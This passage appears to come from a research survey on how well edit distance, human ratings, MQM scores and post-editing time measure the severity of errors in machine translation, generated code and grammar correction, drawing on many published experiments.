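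Neither kind of measure would reveal the problem. An error that escapes correction adds nothing to the edit distance, because the text stays the same, and adds no repair time. If every fix takes one edit, the total distance per 1,000 drafts falls from 92 to 15, while the clock time falls by more than 90%. Judging by either score, the machine would seem to have become much better, even though the drafts were equally bad in both cases.

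The loss of 33.5 minutes applies only if the true error rate is more than ten times the threshold of 0.85%, because a corrector who underestimates the rate tenfold will then still check a little. If the true rate is 5% and the corrector believes it is 0.5%, the corrector doesn't check at all and the loss is 15.6 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes in the example, so a corrector who is unsure should lean towards suspicion.

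Lijo calculates, though, that a corrector would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that a machine's error rate is below 0.85%. Few correctors will have such a record for the exact kind of task in front of them, so in practice much of the variation in checking time may come from differences in what they believe the error rate is.

### If the search is not random

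The exponential formula describes a rather disorganised reader. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) noted that it was fairly realistic for many military searches but had definite drawbacks in other applications. A perfect searcher covers the ground in strips, without gaps or overlaps, so the chance of success rises in a straight line and reaches 100% once everything has been covered. With the same effort, a random searcher has a 63% chance. Koopman placed real searches between these extremes, and the Coast Guard guide argues that the random curve may be more realistic under operational conditions, with poor visibility, tired observers and imprecise navigation. By analogy, the formula should suit a tired or interrupted reader better than one who methodically compares every sentence with the source.

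The difference matters because a straight line leads to all-or-nothing checking. Suppose that one complete reading takes 10 minutes and finds any error. Every minute then brings the same benefit, so if the first is worthwhile, all ten are. With q = 10% and R = 10, the corrector should spend 10 minutes if c, the time lost to an escaped error, is above 110 minutes, and none if it is below. Checking time is then an even weaker indicator of the stakes than under the exponential formula, since it is the same when c is 600 minutes as when it is 60,000. Over-trust can still waste a lot of time. When c is 600, a corrector who believes that the error rate is 1% skips the check and loses 49 minutes per draft on average.

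Industrial engineers have calculated the inspection speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors, both for random search (*The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy*) and for systematic search (*Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*). The little evidence on people favours the systematic model. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect circuit boards and varied the share of faulty boards and the costs. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans. When they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected when they stopped. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* reports that ten people on a more complex task also stopped after whole scans, but often used simpler decision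 rules. Lijo's AI reviewers also mostly checked everything or nothing.

These results count against the logarithmic formula as a description of behaviour, and the 33.5-minute figure depends on that formula. The direction of the effect is more robust. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, believing the error rate is lower never makes it worthwhile to check for longer, because it reduces the expected benefit of each extra minute but not the minute's cost. In simulations with two other curves, over-trust led to faster checking and more errors getting through in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the remaining one, checking was no slower and no fewer errors got through.

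### If there are several errors

The model also allows at most one error per draft, which is unrealistic for a long translation or a program. Fortunately, the formula for V* doesn't need this assumption. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe a rule by Goel and Okumoto for when to stop testing software:

T = (1/b) × ln(ab/C)

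Here a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate at which testing finds each one, and C is the cost of testing per unit of time divided by the extra cost of fixing a fault after release. Replacing b with 1/k and C with 1/(c − R) gives Lijo's formula, with the expected number of errors in place of q. If a draft contains three errors on average, the best checking time in the example is about 29 minutes, and the expected number of errors left at the end is still 0.0085. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, also find that testing should end when a constant number of errors remains, even if testing continues after release.

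Checking time becomes more informative if the corrector is unsure how many errors to expect, because each error found is then a reason to suspect more. *When Should One Stop Testing Software? (2016)*, a blog post about a 1988 paper by Dalal and Mallows, simulates such a case with a program containing 1,250 bugs. The rule compares the number of bugs found so far with a threshold that rises over time, and testing stops when the threshold reaches that number. In the simulation this happened after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left. A program with more bugs would have needed longer testing, so the time here reflects how many errors are actually present and how fast they turn up. Their severity again enters only as an average cost.

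People may not follow such a rule closely. *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search* notes that searchers who don't know how many targets there are have trouble deciding when to stop, and miss many of them. The errors may also depend on one another, as when a reader can't spot one until another has been corrected. Awasthi and Chaudhary describe a model for such faults in which detection starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so a very short check would find few errors.

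Lijo also considers a corrector who stops at the first error. The longer the corrector searches without finding one, the more likely the draft is clean, and the corrector gives up once the probability that it contains an error falls to 0.85%. The share of drafts with an escaped error is then no longer quite constant. It falls from 0.84% at an original error rate of 2% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more errors escape when the machine is better.

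Stopping early also changes what correction time measures. With an error rate of 10%, checking a clean draft takes the full 13 minutes or so, while a corrector who finds an error does so after about 4 minutes on average. If the repair takes seconds, as it does for a missing "not", drafts in which the corrector finds an error take less time than clean ones, so a long correction time may mean only that the draft had no errors.

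The model leaves out false alarms, which can mislead in the other direction. Lijo notes that they add repair time without affecting the number of escapes. They also add to the edit distance if the corrector rewrites a passage that was already right, so over-editing can raise both repair time and edit distance where the severity is zero.

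## Comparisons of edit distance with human ratings

Edit distance leaves out the work of finding an error and the harm the error could do. It may still track severity to some extent, because a garbled sentence usually needs more changes than a nearly perfect one. To measure how closely, researchers have some people correct a set of outputs and others rate the same outputs, then calculate the correlation between edit distance and rating. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the scores lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A good translation has a low HTER and a high rating, so the correlations are negative, but researchers often omit the minus sign.

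### The original test of HTER

Snover and colleagues introduced HTER in 2006 and tested it on the 200 translations from Arabic that their coached annotators had corrected. Two judges had already rated the fluency and adequacy of these translations for a 2004 evaluation campaign. Snover and colleagues compared the average rating with TER and two other common scores. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, and METEOR matches single words, including words with the same stem.

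| Score | Correlation using four independent references | Correlation using a corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| TER | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| METEOR | 0.55 | 0.60 |

HTER correlated best with the human ratings, at 0.63. The two judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.48, lower than HTER's correlation with either judge (0.51 and 0.58).

This is less strange than it sounds. Each judge makes errors, and averaging the ratings cancels some of them out. If the judges' errors are independent, even a perfect measure of the quality they were trying to rate would have a correlation with their average of only

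√(2 × 0.478 / (1 + 0.478)) = 0.80

HTER's 0.63 is 78% of that maximum, so its correlation with the underlying quality may have been nearly 0.8.

Snover and colleagues concluded that people who evaluate translations should correct them and count the edits instead of giving subjective ratings. That goes too far. More raters can make an average rating more reliable, but a missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and still counts as one edit, even if many people correct the sentence.

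### A larger test

HTER became the usual substitute for human ratings, especially in quality estimation, where programs predict how good a translation is without seeing a reference. *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2016) argued that researchers were relying too heavily on one small experiment by Snover and colleagues. The experiment covered one language pair and only two systems, one among the best and one among the worst, and such a contrast can exaggerate a correlation. Annotators who had learned TER's rules may also have given HTER an advantage over BLEU, as Snover and colleagues had mentioned. The objection about the two systems is weaker, since Snover and colleagues found no significant difference when they used only one of them.

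Graham and colleagues repeated the test with translations by 131 systems in nine language pairs. Their volunteer post-editors didn't know the purpose of the work and were instructed only to make as few changes as possible. Crowd workers then rated from 0 to 100 how well each translation expressed the meaning of a human reference. To exclude careless raters, the researchers hid deliberately damaged translations among the real ones and dropped anyone who couldn't reliably tell them apart. Each translation received 15 to 80 usable ratings.

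The correlation between HTER and the ratings ranged from 0.54 for English to German to 0.78 for German to English. The average over the nine language pairs was 0.64, almost the same as in the original experiment. The differences between pairs may be partly due to chance, because some pairs had only 70 translations. With a sample of that size, a measured correlation of 0.6 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.73.

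With at least 15 ratings per translation, noise in the ratings can't explain much of the gap between the correlation of 0.64 and 1. Part of the gap probably comes from the habits of individual post-editors, and part from their correcting grammar as well as meaning, while the raters judged only meaning. The rest presumably comes from HTER weighting all edits equally.

In Graham and colleagues' study, the correlation with human ratings depended more on which text the output was compared with than on which metric was used. TER's average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.32 when they used an independent reference instead of the corrected version. Replacing TER with BLEU on the corrected versions raised the correlation significantly for two language pairs and made no significant difference for the other seven.

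### Perfect scores for imperfect translations

Graham and colleagues also looked at English–Spanish data from a 2013 quality estimation contest, in which HTER had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings. Many translations had an HTER of zero, meaning the post-editor had changed nothing, but their ratings varied widely. Two of these translations were each rated 43%, for different reasons.

One output translated "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought" into ungrammatical Spanish, and the post-editor missed the error. The other translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), which is acceptable. The raters wrongly gave it a low rating because they were comparing it with a reference that called him "sincero" (sincere), so its HTER of zero was correct.

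The researchers then ranked the contest's 17 entries again, scoring them against ratings instead of HTER. The fifth-place entry moved up to first, and the second-place entry dropped to seventh. A correlation of 0.68 is fairly high for the field, but it was not high enough to make the two measures interchangeable.

### Averages and single sentences

The MLQE-PE dataset of Fomicheva and colleagues allows a more detailed comparison because professional translators rated its sentences against the source text, and the post-editors couldn't see the ratings. The table gives the results for one of its test sets.

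| Language pair | Average rating | Average HTER | Correlation between single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 82.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Romanian–English | 69.2 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| English–Japanese | 68.0 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| English–Czech | 66.9 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| English–Chinese | 62.9 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Estonian–English | 60.1 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Pashto–English | 53.5 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
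| Khmer–English | 46.6 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Nepali–English | 36.5 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The correlation between average rating and average HTER is 0.90 across the ten language pairs, but the correlation for individual sentences within a pair averages only 0.46.

A simple model explains how both can be true. Suppose that HTER and the rating each consist of the translation's quality plus a deviation unrelated to quality, and that quality and the deviations vary by the same amount. The correlation between HTER and the rating is then 0.5 for single sentences. Averaging 1,000 sentences makes the deviations about 32 times smaller (the square root of 1,000) but preserves the differences in quality between language pairs, so the averages correlate almost perfectly.

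The "rusted pub" example received a low rating despite few edits, while the example of the two fighters received a high rating despite a complete rewrite. In such cases, edit distance and human ratings disagree in opposite directions, so the disagreements offset each other in an average.

Averaging cancels deviations only if they go in both directions. If all the post-editors for one language rewrite more than necessary, its average HTER will be too high however many sentences they correct. English–Japanese and English–Czech, for instance, have similar ratings but HTERs of 0.36 and 0.26. English–Chinese has a lower rating than either but an HTER of only 0.23. Different editing habits may be part of the reason, since Fomicheva and colleagues used paid editors from the translation company Unbabel for German and Chinese and professional translators for the other languages.

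It isn't clear why the correlation for single sentences is so low in Japanese and Chinese. Neither language puts spaces between words, so the number of word edits depends on how a program splits the text, which may add noise. For German, the problem is probably that most of the translations were good. When nearly all scores are close together, chance differences make up more of the variation.

Average HTER may therefore be good enough for choosing between two translation systems of clearly different quality, if the same people correct the output of both. It is much less useful for finding the dangerous sentences in a document. If one sentence in 1,000 loses its "not", neither average HTER nor the average human rating would change much.

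The systems in MLQE-PE date from around 2020. *LocQE* (2026) includes a smaller comparison on recent commercial translations from English into German, some of which an AI system had already revised. Raters scored 644 of them with error span annotation. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with TER measured against the final human version, compared with 0.48 for the same language pair in MLQE-PE. The texts were different and the raters were language technology practitioners, not professional translators, so better machine translation may not be the only reason for the drop.

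The same comparison included COMET, a program trained to predict human ratings from the source, the translation and the corrected version. Its correlation was 0.40, twice that of TER. This suggests that the texts contain a good deal of information about quality that counting edits misses.

### Same errors, different editors

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, examine how much an edit distance depends on who corrects the text. They had two groups correct French machine translations of English research abstracts on natural language processing (NLP). One group was made up of 16 NLP experts, most of whom knew the subject better than they knew translation, and the other of four translators and linguists. They told both groups to make the text acceptable for publication in a French journal.

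| Translation system | HTER, NLP experts | HTER, translators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 13.8% | 7.1% |
| Systran | 19.7% | 8.5% |
| eTranslation | 24.4% | 10.6% |

The three systems rank in the same order by HTER whether translators or NLP experts correct their outputs. But the weakest system has a lower HTER when translators correct its outputs than the best system has when NLP experts do.

However, the experts corrected 95 texts and the translators 242, with only 24 in common. It seems unlikely that the experts had worse translations to correct, because the average COMET score of the uncorrected texts was slightly higher for the experts (77.8) than for the translators (76.3).

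The 24 shared texts allow a fairer comparison. Minder and colleagues checked them by hand and classified what the editors had done with each passage.

| | NLP experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors changed | 285 | 227 |
| Machine errors left in | 68 | 131 |
| Correct passages changed | 132 | 75 |

The experts and the translators edited identical machine translations, but the experts made 115 more changes. Of these, 58 were to errors and 57 to passages that were already correct, so about half of the difference came from better detection of errors and half from over-editing.

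Minder and colleagues also scored the texts with the MQM weights of 0, 1, 5 and 25. The average quality score rose from 62 for the machine output to 87 after the experts' corrections, but only to 78 after the translators'. The translators' low HTER scores were therefore partly due to errors they had missed, possibly because they didn't know the field's terminology.

The MQM scores reflected a difference in error severity that the HTER scores did not. The MQM gap was particularly large between Systran and eTranslation, which made a larger share of major and critical errors. In the experts' HTER scores, the gap between these two systems (4.7 points) was smaller than the gap between DeepL and Systran (5.9 points). This comparison is rough because the HTER scores cover all the texts, while the MQM scores cover only the shared ones.

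The corrected version is also not always better than the original. In the German sample from *LocQE*, raters preferred the final human version to the machine translation 61% of the time, preferred the machine translation 14% of the time, and otherwise scored them equally. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) compares MQM scores before and after post-editing. Corrections by people and by language models both reduced the total number of errors but made some passages worse. For those passages, edit distance measures how far the original is from a worse version.

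### Why quality estimation moved to ratings

WMT gradually stopped using HTER as the standard for quality estimation. In 2020 it ran separate contests for predicting direct assessment (DA) and predicting post-editing effort (*Results on the Quality Estimation Shared Task*). *TransQuest* (2020), which describes a quality estimation system, cites the doubts raised by Graham and colleagues and calls DA the current practice.

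By 2022, the organisers still supplied HTER scores but no longer asked participants to predict them (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*). They also added MQM scores for three language pairs, because DA and post-edits can obscure where an error is and how much it matters. In the 2025 round, the human scores came from error span annotation for 14 language pairs and from MQM for the other two (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

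One of the 2025 contests, in which programs correct machine translations, still uses edit distance. The organisers measured how much the corrections raised the COMET score, both overall and relative to the amount of editing. Edit distance here helps show whether a correction was efficient, not how serious the original error was.

The ratings that replaced HTER have problems too. Freitag and colleagues compared WMT's 2020 ratings with MQM scores from professional translators who could see the whole document. Among ten English–German translations, three of them by people, one human translation ranked last in the WMT ratings but third in the MQM scores, behind the other two human translations. A low correlation between HTER and a set of ratings could therefore be due to flaws in the ratings. This result doesn't show that DA must fail, because WMT had collected less than one usable rating per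 sentence on average, far fewer than Graham and colleagues.

There is some direct evidence that overall ratings reflect the severity of errors, which an unweighted edit distance does not take into account. In Kocmi and colleagues' trial of error span annotation, the overall score correlated at 0.52 with the number of major errors in a passage but only at 0.20 with the number of minor ones. The raters marked the errors just before giving the score, which may have strengthened the link.

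### Severity measured by consequences

A more direct way to estimate severity is to use the uncorrected output and see what goes wrong. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, did this with machine-translated tests for language models. They had several language models mark the translation errors, then estimated how the errors affected the accuracy of the models taking the tests. They accounted for whether a model could answer the English original and whether the original was faulty. Translation errors were associated with an accuracy drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points.

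Some of the translation errors that accompanied wrong answers were very small. A Slovenian translation of a mathematics problem changed feet to metres, which made the calculation invalid. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. A French translation of a question about morality rendered "wrong" as "faux", meaning false, which turned a moral judgment into a factual one. In each case, a model answered the question correctly in English but incorrectly in translation.

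A post-editor could fix each of these phrases by changing a word or two. Thellmann and colleagues don't report edit distances, so their study can't show how often small edits correct serious errors. The models also marked errors imprecisely, since even the best agreed only moderately with professional linguists about where the errors were. But the study measures actual consequences, unlike HTER or a rating from 0 to 100.

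### Programmers' ratings of generated code

For code, a program's behaviour provides a check that translation lacks. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, compared programmers' ratings both with test results and with a measure of edit distance:

edit similarity = 1 − character edit distance / length of the longer program

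The score measured distance to a reference solution rather than to a corrected version of the same code, so it is closer to TER than to HTER. A correct program that solves the problem differently gets a low similarity.

The researchers recruited 49 professional programmers and kept the data from 46. Each programmer saw 12 short Python tasks, each with tests, a reference solution and a program generated by one of five models, all now long out of date. They rated each generated program from 1 to 5 on its accuracy, its usefulness as a starting point and the effort needed to correct it.

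| Score | Correlation with usefulness | Correlation with (low) estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Passing all tests | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Edit similarity predicted estimated effort less well than the tests did, even though it should be well suited to measuring effort. The choice of tasks may have lowered its correlations, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many programs that passed the tests despite low similarity or failed them despite high similarity.

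Similarity was most useful for programs that failed. Of the 77 programs that passed the tests, programmers rated all but two as at least somewhat useful, so the distance to the reference solution added little. But they also gave at least that rating to 42% of the programs that failed, and few of these had low similarity. Dibia and colleagues therefore combined the two scores:

combined score = the smaller of 1 and (test result + edit similarity)

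The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A program that passes gets the full score however much it differs from the reference, while one that fails gets partial credit for being close to it. The correlation with usefulness rose to 0.70.

Usefulness in this study is nearly the same as ease of correction. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.94, though the same person gave both in quick succession, which probably made them more alike. In one example, a program for counting even and odd digits failed its tests but needed only a call to a function that removes the minus sign from negative numbers. The programmers considered it useful because the fix was short.

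Such a rating helps little in judging severity, because a fault that is easy to fix can still do harm if nobody fixes it. The programmers also had the tests and a correct solution in front of them, which made the fault much easier to find than it would be in ordinary work. They could therefore rate code with a well-hidden bug and a one-line fix as highly useful, even though the bug could do great damage in a program that people rely on.

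## Experiments that record people while they correct text

Koponen's translators and the programmers who rated generated code only estimated how much effort a correction would take. Other experiments measure that effort by having participants work in an editing program that logs their keystrokes and the time they spend on each sentence. Some participants also sit in front of an eye tracker.

### Which scores track editing time

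Scarton and colleagues had five professional translators correct the same 1,047 segments, which 41 systems had translated from English into Spanish. The researchers ranked the segments by editing time per word, averaged over the five translators, and compared this ranking with rankings based on other scores, including direct assessment (DA) ratings from crowd workers who did no editing.

| Score | Rank correlation with editing time | Time ratio |
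|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| HTER | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| DA | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| TER with an independent reference | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The time ratio shows how well a ranking separates easy segments from hard ones. The researchers cut each ranking in two at every possible place, divided the time per word in the part ranked easier by that in the part ranked harder, and averaged the results. A random ranking gives about 1, while a perfect one would have given 0.39.

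Keystrokes have an advantage here because each translator's typing and timing come from the same session. Someone who rewrites a sentence types more and takes longer, even if nobody else would have rewritten it. The researchers therefore also tested how well one translator's scores predicted the average time of the other four. These are the means of the five translators' correlations:

| Score | With the same translator's time | With the other four translators' time |
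|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| HTER | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| DA | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Editing time | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Keystrokes' lead over HTER shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01, and their lead over ratings from 0.25 to 0.04. The correlation for ratings rises, probably because an average over four people contains less personal noise than one person's time. Even a translator's own editing time correlates at only 0.61 with that of the other four, so much of any single timing depends on who is editing. For learning about the sentence, logging one editor's keystrokes adds very little to comparing the output with its corrected version.

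### Which errors take time

To connect time with errors, researchers need to know what was wrong with each sentence. For *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing Effort* (2017), Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues used eight passages from English newspaper articles that Google Translate had translated into Dutch. Two of the researchers marked the errors in all 63 sentences and kept only the errors they agreed on. They gave each error a weight from 0, for a change that isn't really a mistake, to 4, for contradictions and other problems that make the text very hard to understand.

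Thirteen professional translators and ten translation students then each corrected four passages to publishable quality while software logged their keystrokes and eye movements. This produced 721 corrected sentences. For each sentence, the researchers divided the sum of the error weights by the number of words. Their statistical models allowed for differences between participants and between sentences.

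Sentences whose errors had a higher total weight had a higher HTER. They also took longer to edit, and the editors typed in more separate bursts and rested their eyes on the text more often. Two other process measures, how long the eyes rested each time and the share of editing time spent pausing, did not change significantly with the total weight.

The measures differed more when Daems and colleagues looked at types of error. Editing time depended most on coherence errors, typically passages that made no logical sense. Agreement errors (such as a singular verb with a plural subject) and spelling errors predicted HTER but none of the process measures. Some shifts in meaning predicted both HTER and how long participants' eyes rested on the text.

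This is some of the better evidence for process measures, since a passage that makes no sense usually does more harm than a misspelt word. But the total weight combines the number of errors with their severity, so four errors of weight 1 count as much as one of weight 4. The result therefore doesn't show that a serious error takes longer to correct than a slight one. The findings for single types of error are less certain, because the researchers tested many types on only 63 different sentences.

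Daems and colleagues marked coherence errors by reading the Dutch translation without the English source. Anyone who reads the translation can therefore notice these errors, but would need the source to notice the missing "not".

In *Measuring Post-editing Time and Effort for Different Types of Machine Translation Errors*, Zaretskaya, Vela and colleagues (2016) separated the types of error more strictly. They chose English–German translations that each contained only one error, put braces around it, and asked 19 translation students to correct only the marked words. The last column shows roughly what share of the words the students changed.

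| Type of error | Sentences | Average seconds | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly literal phrase | 18 | 57.6 | 0.43 |
| Name of a company, product or book | 6 | 55.6 | 0.30 |
| Other mistranslation | 41 | 46.8 | 0.26 |
| Function word, such as an article | 30 | 37.2 | 0.18 |
| Word order | 9 | 37.0 | 0.16 |
| Omission | 12 | 33.0 | 0.17 |
| Word form | 34 | 32.8 | 0.18 |
| Punctuation and typography | 7 | 27.1 | 0.36 |
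| Wrong number | 1 | 26.4 | 0.12 |

The times seem to depend mainly on how hard it is to find the right words. An overly literal phrase is often understandable, but the students needed almost a minute to think of something better. Omissions, which can include a missing "not", took just over half as long. The wrong number was among the quickest errors to fix, but this is only an illustration because it is based on one sentence.

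Across all 861 corrections, the correlation between time and the share of words changed was only 0.10. Sentence length partly explains this, because longer sentences took more time but the same edit changes a smaller share of their words. Adjusting for length would raise the correlation to about 0.2 at most. Every sentence had exactly one error, and this narrow range probably lowered the correlation too.

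Because of the braces, the students didn't have to look for the errors, so these times leave out the search.

### Sentences that need few changes or none

Searching and reading matter most when there is little to correct. Koponen compared sentences with similarly few edits and found that those the translators had judged to need heavy editing differed from the others in length and in how many words had been moved. The editors had changed about the same share of the words in both groups (23% and 21%), but had moved 24% of the words in the badly rated sentences and 15% in the others. The translators' ratings fell most clearly when words had to move two or more places, a distance that TER ignores.

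Koponen also examined the reverse case, in which the translators had expected a sentence to need few edits but it received many. In these sentences, the editors had often changed only the form of a word, such as the ending of an adjective. An editor can make such changes almost without thinking, but each one adds a full edit to the score.

The students in Zaretskaya's experiment corrected word order errors slightly faster than average, which seems to contradict Koponen. Word order may look harder to correct than it is. But the students' sentences were only about ten words long and the error was already marked, while Koponen's badly rated sentences were much longer. The difficulty may be seeing what belongs where in a long sentence.

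Popović, Lommel and colleagues (2014) show a clear effect of sentence length in *Relations between different types of post-editing operations, cognitive effort and temporal effort*. They divided 2,525 French-to-English translations by quality and by whether correcting them took more or less than 40 seconds. The table gives the average number of words per sentence.

| | Corrected quickly | Corrected slowly |
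|---|---|---|
| Good translations | 22.7 | 43.2 |
| Poor translations | 21.2 | 40.6 |

Slowly corrected sentences were almost twice as long as quickly corrected ones, whatever their quality. Within each quality group, slowly and quickly corrected sentences received nearly the same number of edits per word, so total correction time was a poor guide to quality.

Grammar correction provides a much larger set of timings. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) presents the PEET dataset, in which eight professional editors corrected three versions of 5,789 English sentences, for a total of 17,367 timed corrections. The versions were the original sentence and two outputs from grammar-correction programs, and a different editor corrected each one. The originals took 31 seconds on average to correct, and the programs' outputs took about 27.

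The researchers then used linear regression to predict the time from the length of the sentence, the number of edits of each type, and whether the sentence was already correct. Edits in a category that consists mostly of paraphrasing and rewriting had the largest influence, and an increase of one standard deviation in their number added about 10 seconds. The same increase added 4.6 seconds for punctuation, 4.0 for prepositions and 3.4 for verbs.

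A sentence that needed no change took 3.3 seconds less than its other features would predict, the fifth-largest of the 25 effects compared. Vadehra and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a sentence needs correcting is one of the main influences on editing time. That is plausible, but the 3.3 seconds measures only the difference between correct and incorrect sentences, after allowing for the edits. Editors have to read and judge both kinds, so most of the deciding time could be the same for both and would not appear in this figure. The figure also isn't strictly comparable with the other effects, which depend on how much the number of edits varies.

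The predictions of the best version of the model had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times. The edits and the length of the sentence explained about a third of the variation (0.565² = 0.32), and the predictions were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average. The remaining variation presumably comes partly from the time spent finding errors and choosing wording, and from differences between editors.

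### Longer texts and pasted passages

A better edit distance can account for more of the editing time. To test their compression distance, Devatine and Abraham had a language model answer 200 accounting questions. Four accountants corrected every answer using expert notes, from which they could copy passages. The researchers calculated each distance twice, once from the model's answer alone and once from the answer with the notes added. The table shows how each distance correlated with editing time.

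| Score | Answer alone | Answer and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Character-level Levenshtein | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The contrast between 0.81 and 0.28 makes the compression distance look better than it is. Adding the notes helps the compression distance handle pasted passages, but it makes TER count every unused word of the notes as a deletion by the accountant. The correlations are 0.81, 0.68 and 0.42 when each score is used in its best version.

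TER is also at a disadvantage because it is divided by the length of the text, while the editing time in this experiment is not. The same problem appears when Devatine and Abraham apply the scores to Scarton's translations. The average correlation with total editing time is 0.64 for both the compression distance and the Levenshtein distance, but only 0.31 for TER. In Scarton's own analysis, however, HTER, which makes the same kind of comparison, had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with time per word. Most of the difference probably comes from dividing the time by length, though the two studies also used different types of correlation.

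The compression distance is thus clearly useful when people paste or rearrange whole passages. It had no advantage for Scarton's sentences, which the translators corrected in a program that did not directly support moving blocks of text.

### Why editing time is noisy

Correction time includes work that leaves no trace in the text, but also interruptions. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) asked 15 professional post-editors to take breaks only between documents, but the longest time in the data was still 1,482 seconds per word, or almost 25 minutes. The researchers capped the time before the first edit at 10 seconds per word, and warn that the choice of filter significantly affects the results.

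Other researchers discard long times. Zaretskya and colleagues left out corrections of more than 100 seconds when they described the typical times, which removed 9% of the corrections. Vadehra and colleagues dropped those above 250 seconds, or 2%. Such limits exclude breaks, but they may also exclude long searches for well-hidden errors, where measuring time would add the most information beyond edit distance. In the original HTER experiment, a good correction took several minutes, so a limit of 250 seconds would probably have excluded many careful corrections.

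People also work at different speeds. Scarton's fastest translator averaged 2.4 seconds per word and the slowest 4.2, for the same segments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Zaretskaya and colleagues found that agreement among their students was 0.36 for the amount of editing and only 0.16 for time, even though the braces showed everyone what to correct.

Some of the variation comes from how people type. When a quotation mark was missing, some students inserted it, while others deleted the preceding word and retyped it with the mark. The corrected text is the same, but the second method takes more keystrokes and usually more time. One of Scarton's translators may have edited largely with the mouse, which the software didn't record, so keystroke counts can also vary with how people edit.

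Looking things up adds time too. Zaretskaya's students could consult outside sources, which may partly explain why names took so long. Finding out what a company calls its product in German can take a minute and lead to a one-word change, or to no change if the translation was right.

Comparisons between languages are even harder. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) recorded 18 professional translators working from English into six languages. When translating from scratch, with no machine errors to correct, those working into Italian and Ukrainian took about twice as long per word as those working into Turkish. Each language had only three translators, so personal speed may account for some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a longer correction time in Italian than in Turkish would not show that the Italian output had worse errors.

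The noise can hide differences between translation systems. In the study by Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, each additional point of BLEU saved 0.16 seconds of editing per word. Zouhar and colleagues compared 13 newer systems translating into Czech and found that better systems' output needed fewer changes, but the effect on editing time was erratic. Across all 13, each additional BLEU point added 0.04 seconds per word, but among the best eight it saved 0.51 seconds. Eight people corrected each system's output, one per document, so a few slow editors could easily change the ranking.

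Researchers can reduce the noise from differences in personal speed by having the same people correct every system's output, or by estimating each person's usual speed in the analysis, as Daems and colleagues did. If a company only compares the average minutes of two teams, these differences can still distort the result.

### When retyping is faster than correcting

Correction time also stops rising once the output is so bad that people start again. *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016) found that crowd workers saved time by correcting an automatic transcript, rather than typing from scratch, only if its word error rate was below about 30%.

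According to a summary of *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, the study divided 160 participants into ten groups. One group typed everything from scratch, while the others corrected transcripts with error rates from 15% to 55%. The time taken rose with the error rate up to about 45%, then fell because workers deleted the bad transcripts and typed their own. A transcript with half its words wrong could therefore take less time than one with slightly fewer errors, even though it was further from the correct text.

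The 30% threshold probably doesn't apply to other kinds of work, since it depends on how long the task takes from scratch. It also matters less for speech than it used to. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that current systems can reliably stay below it.

The evidence is mixed on whether correcting machine translations is faster than translating from scratch. Sarti and colleagues found that correcting was consistently faster. In the Czech experiment, however, translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word, and correcting the output of six of the 13 systems took longer.

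### Difficulty or severity

The correlations with editing time don't show whether time tracks severity, because time is the quantity being predicted. The Czech experiment comes closer to testing this. After the post-editors had finished, 17 professional reviewers revised the texts and graded each remaining error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical). Zouhar and colleagues also gave the reviewers one system's raw output and an existing human translation, neither of which anyone had post-edited, and didn't tell them which texts these were.

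| Text given to the reviewers | Severity points per sentence | Similarity before and after review | Review time, seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, already post-edited | 0.28 | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| Existing human translation | 0.59 | 0.87 | 5.3 |
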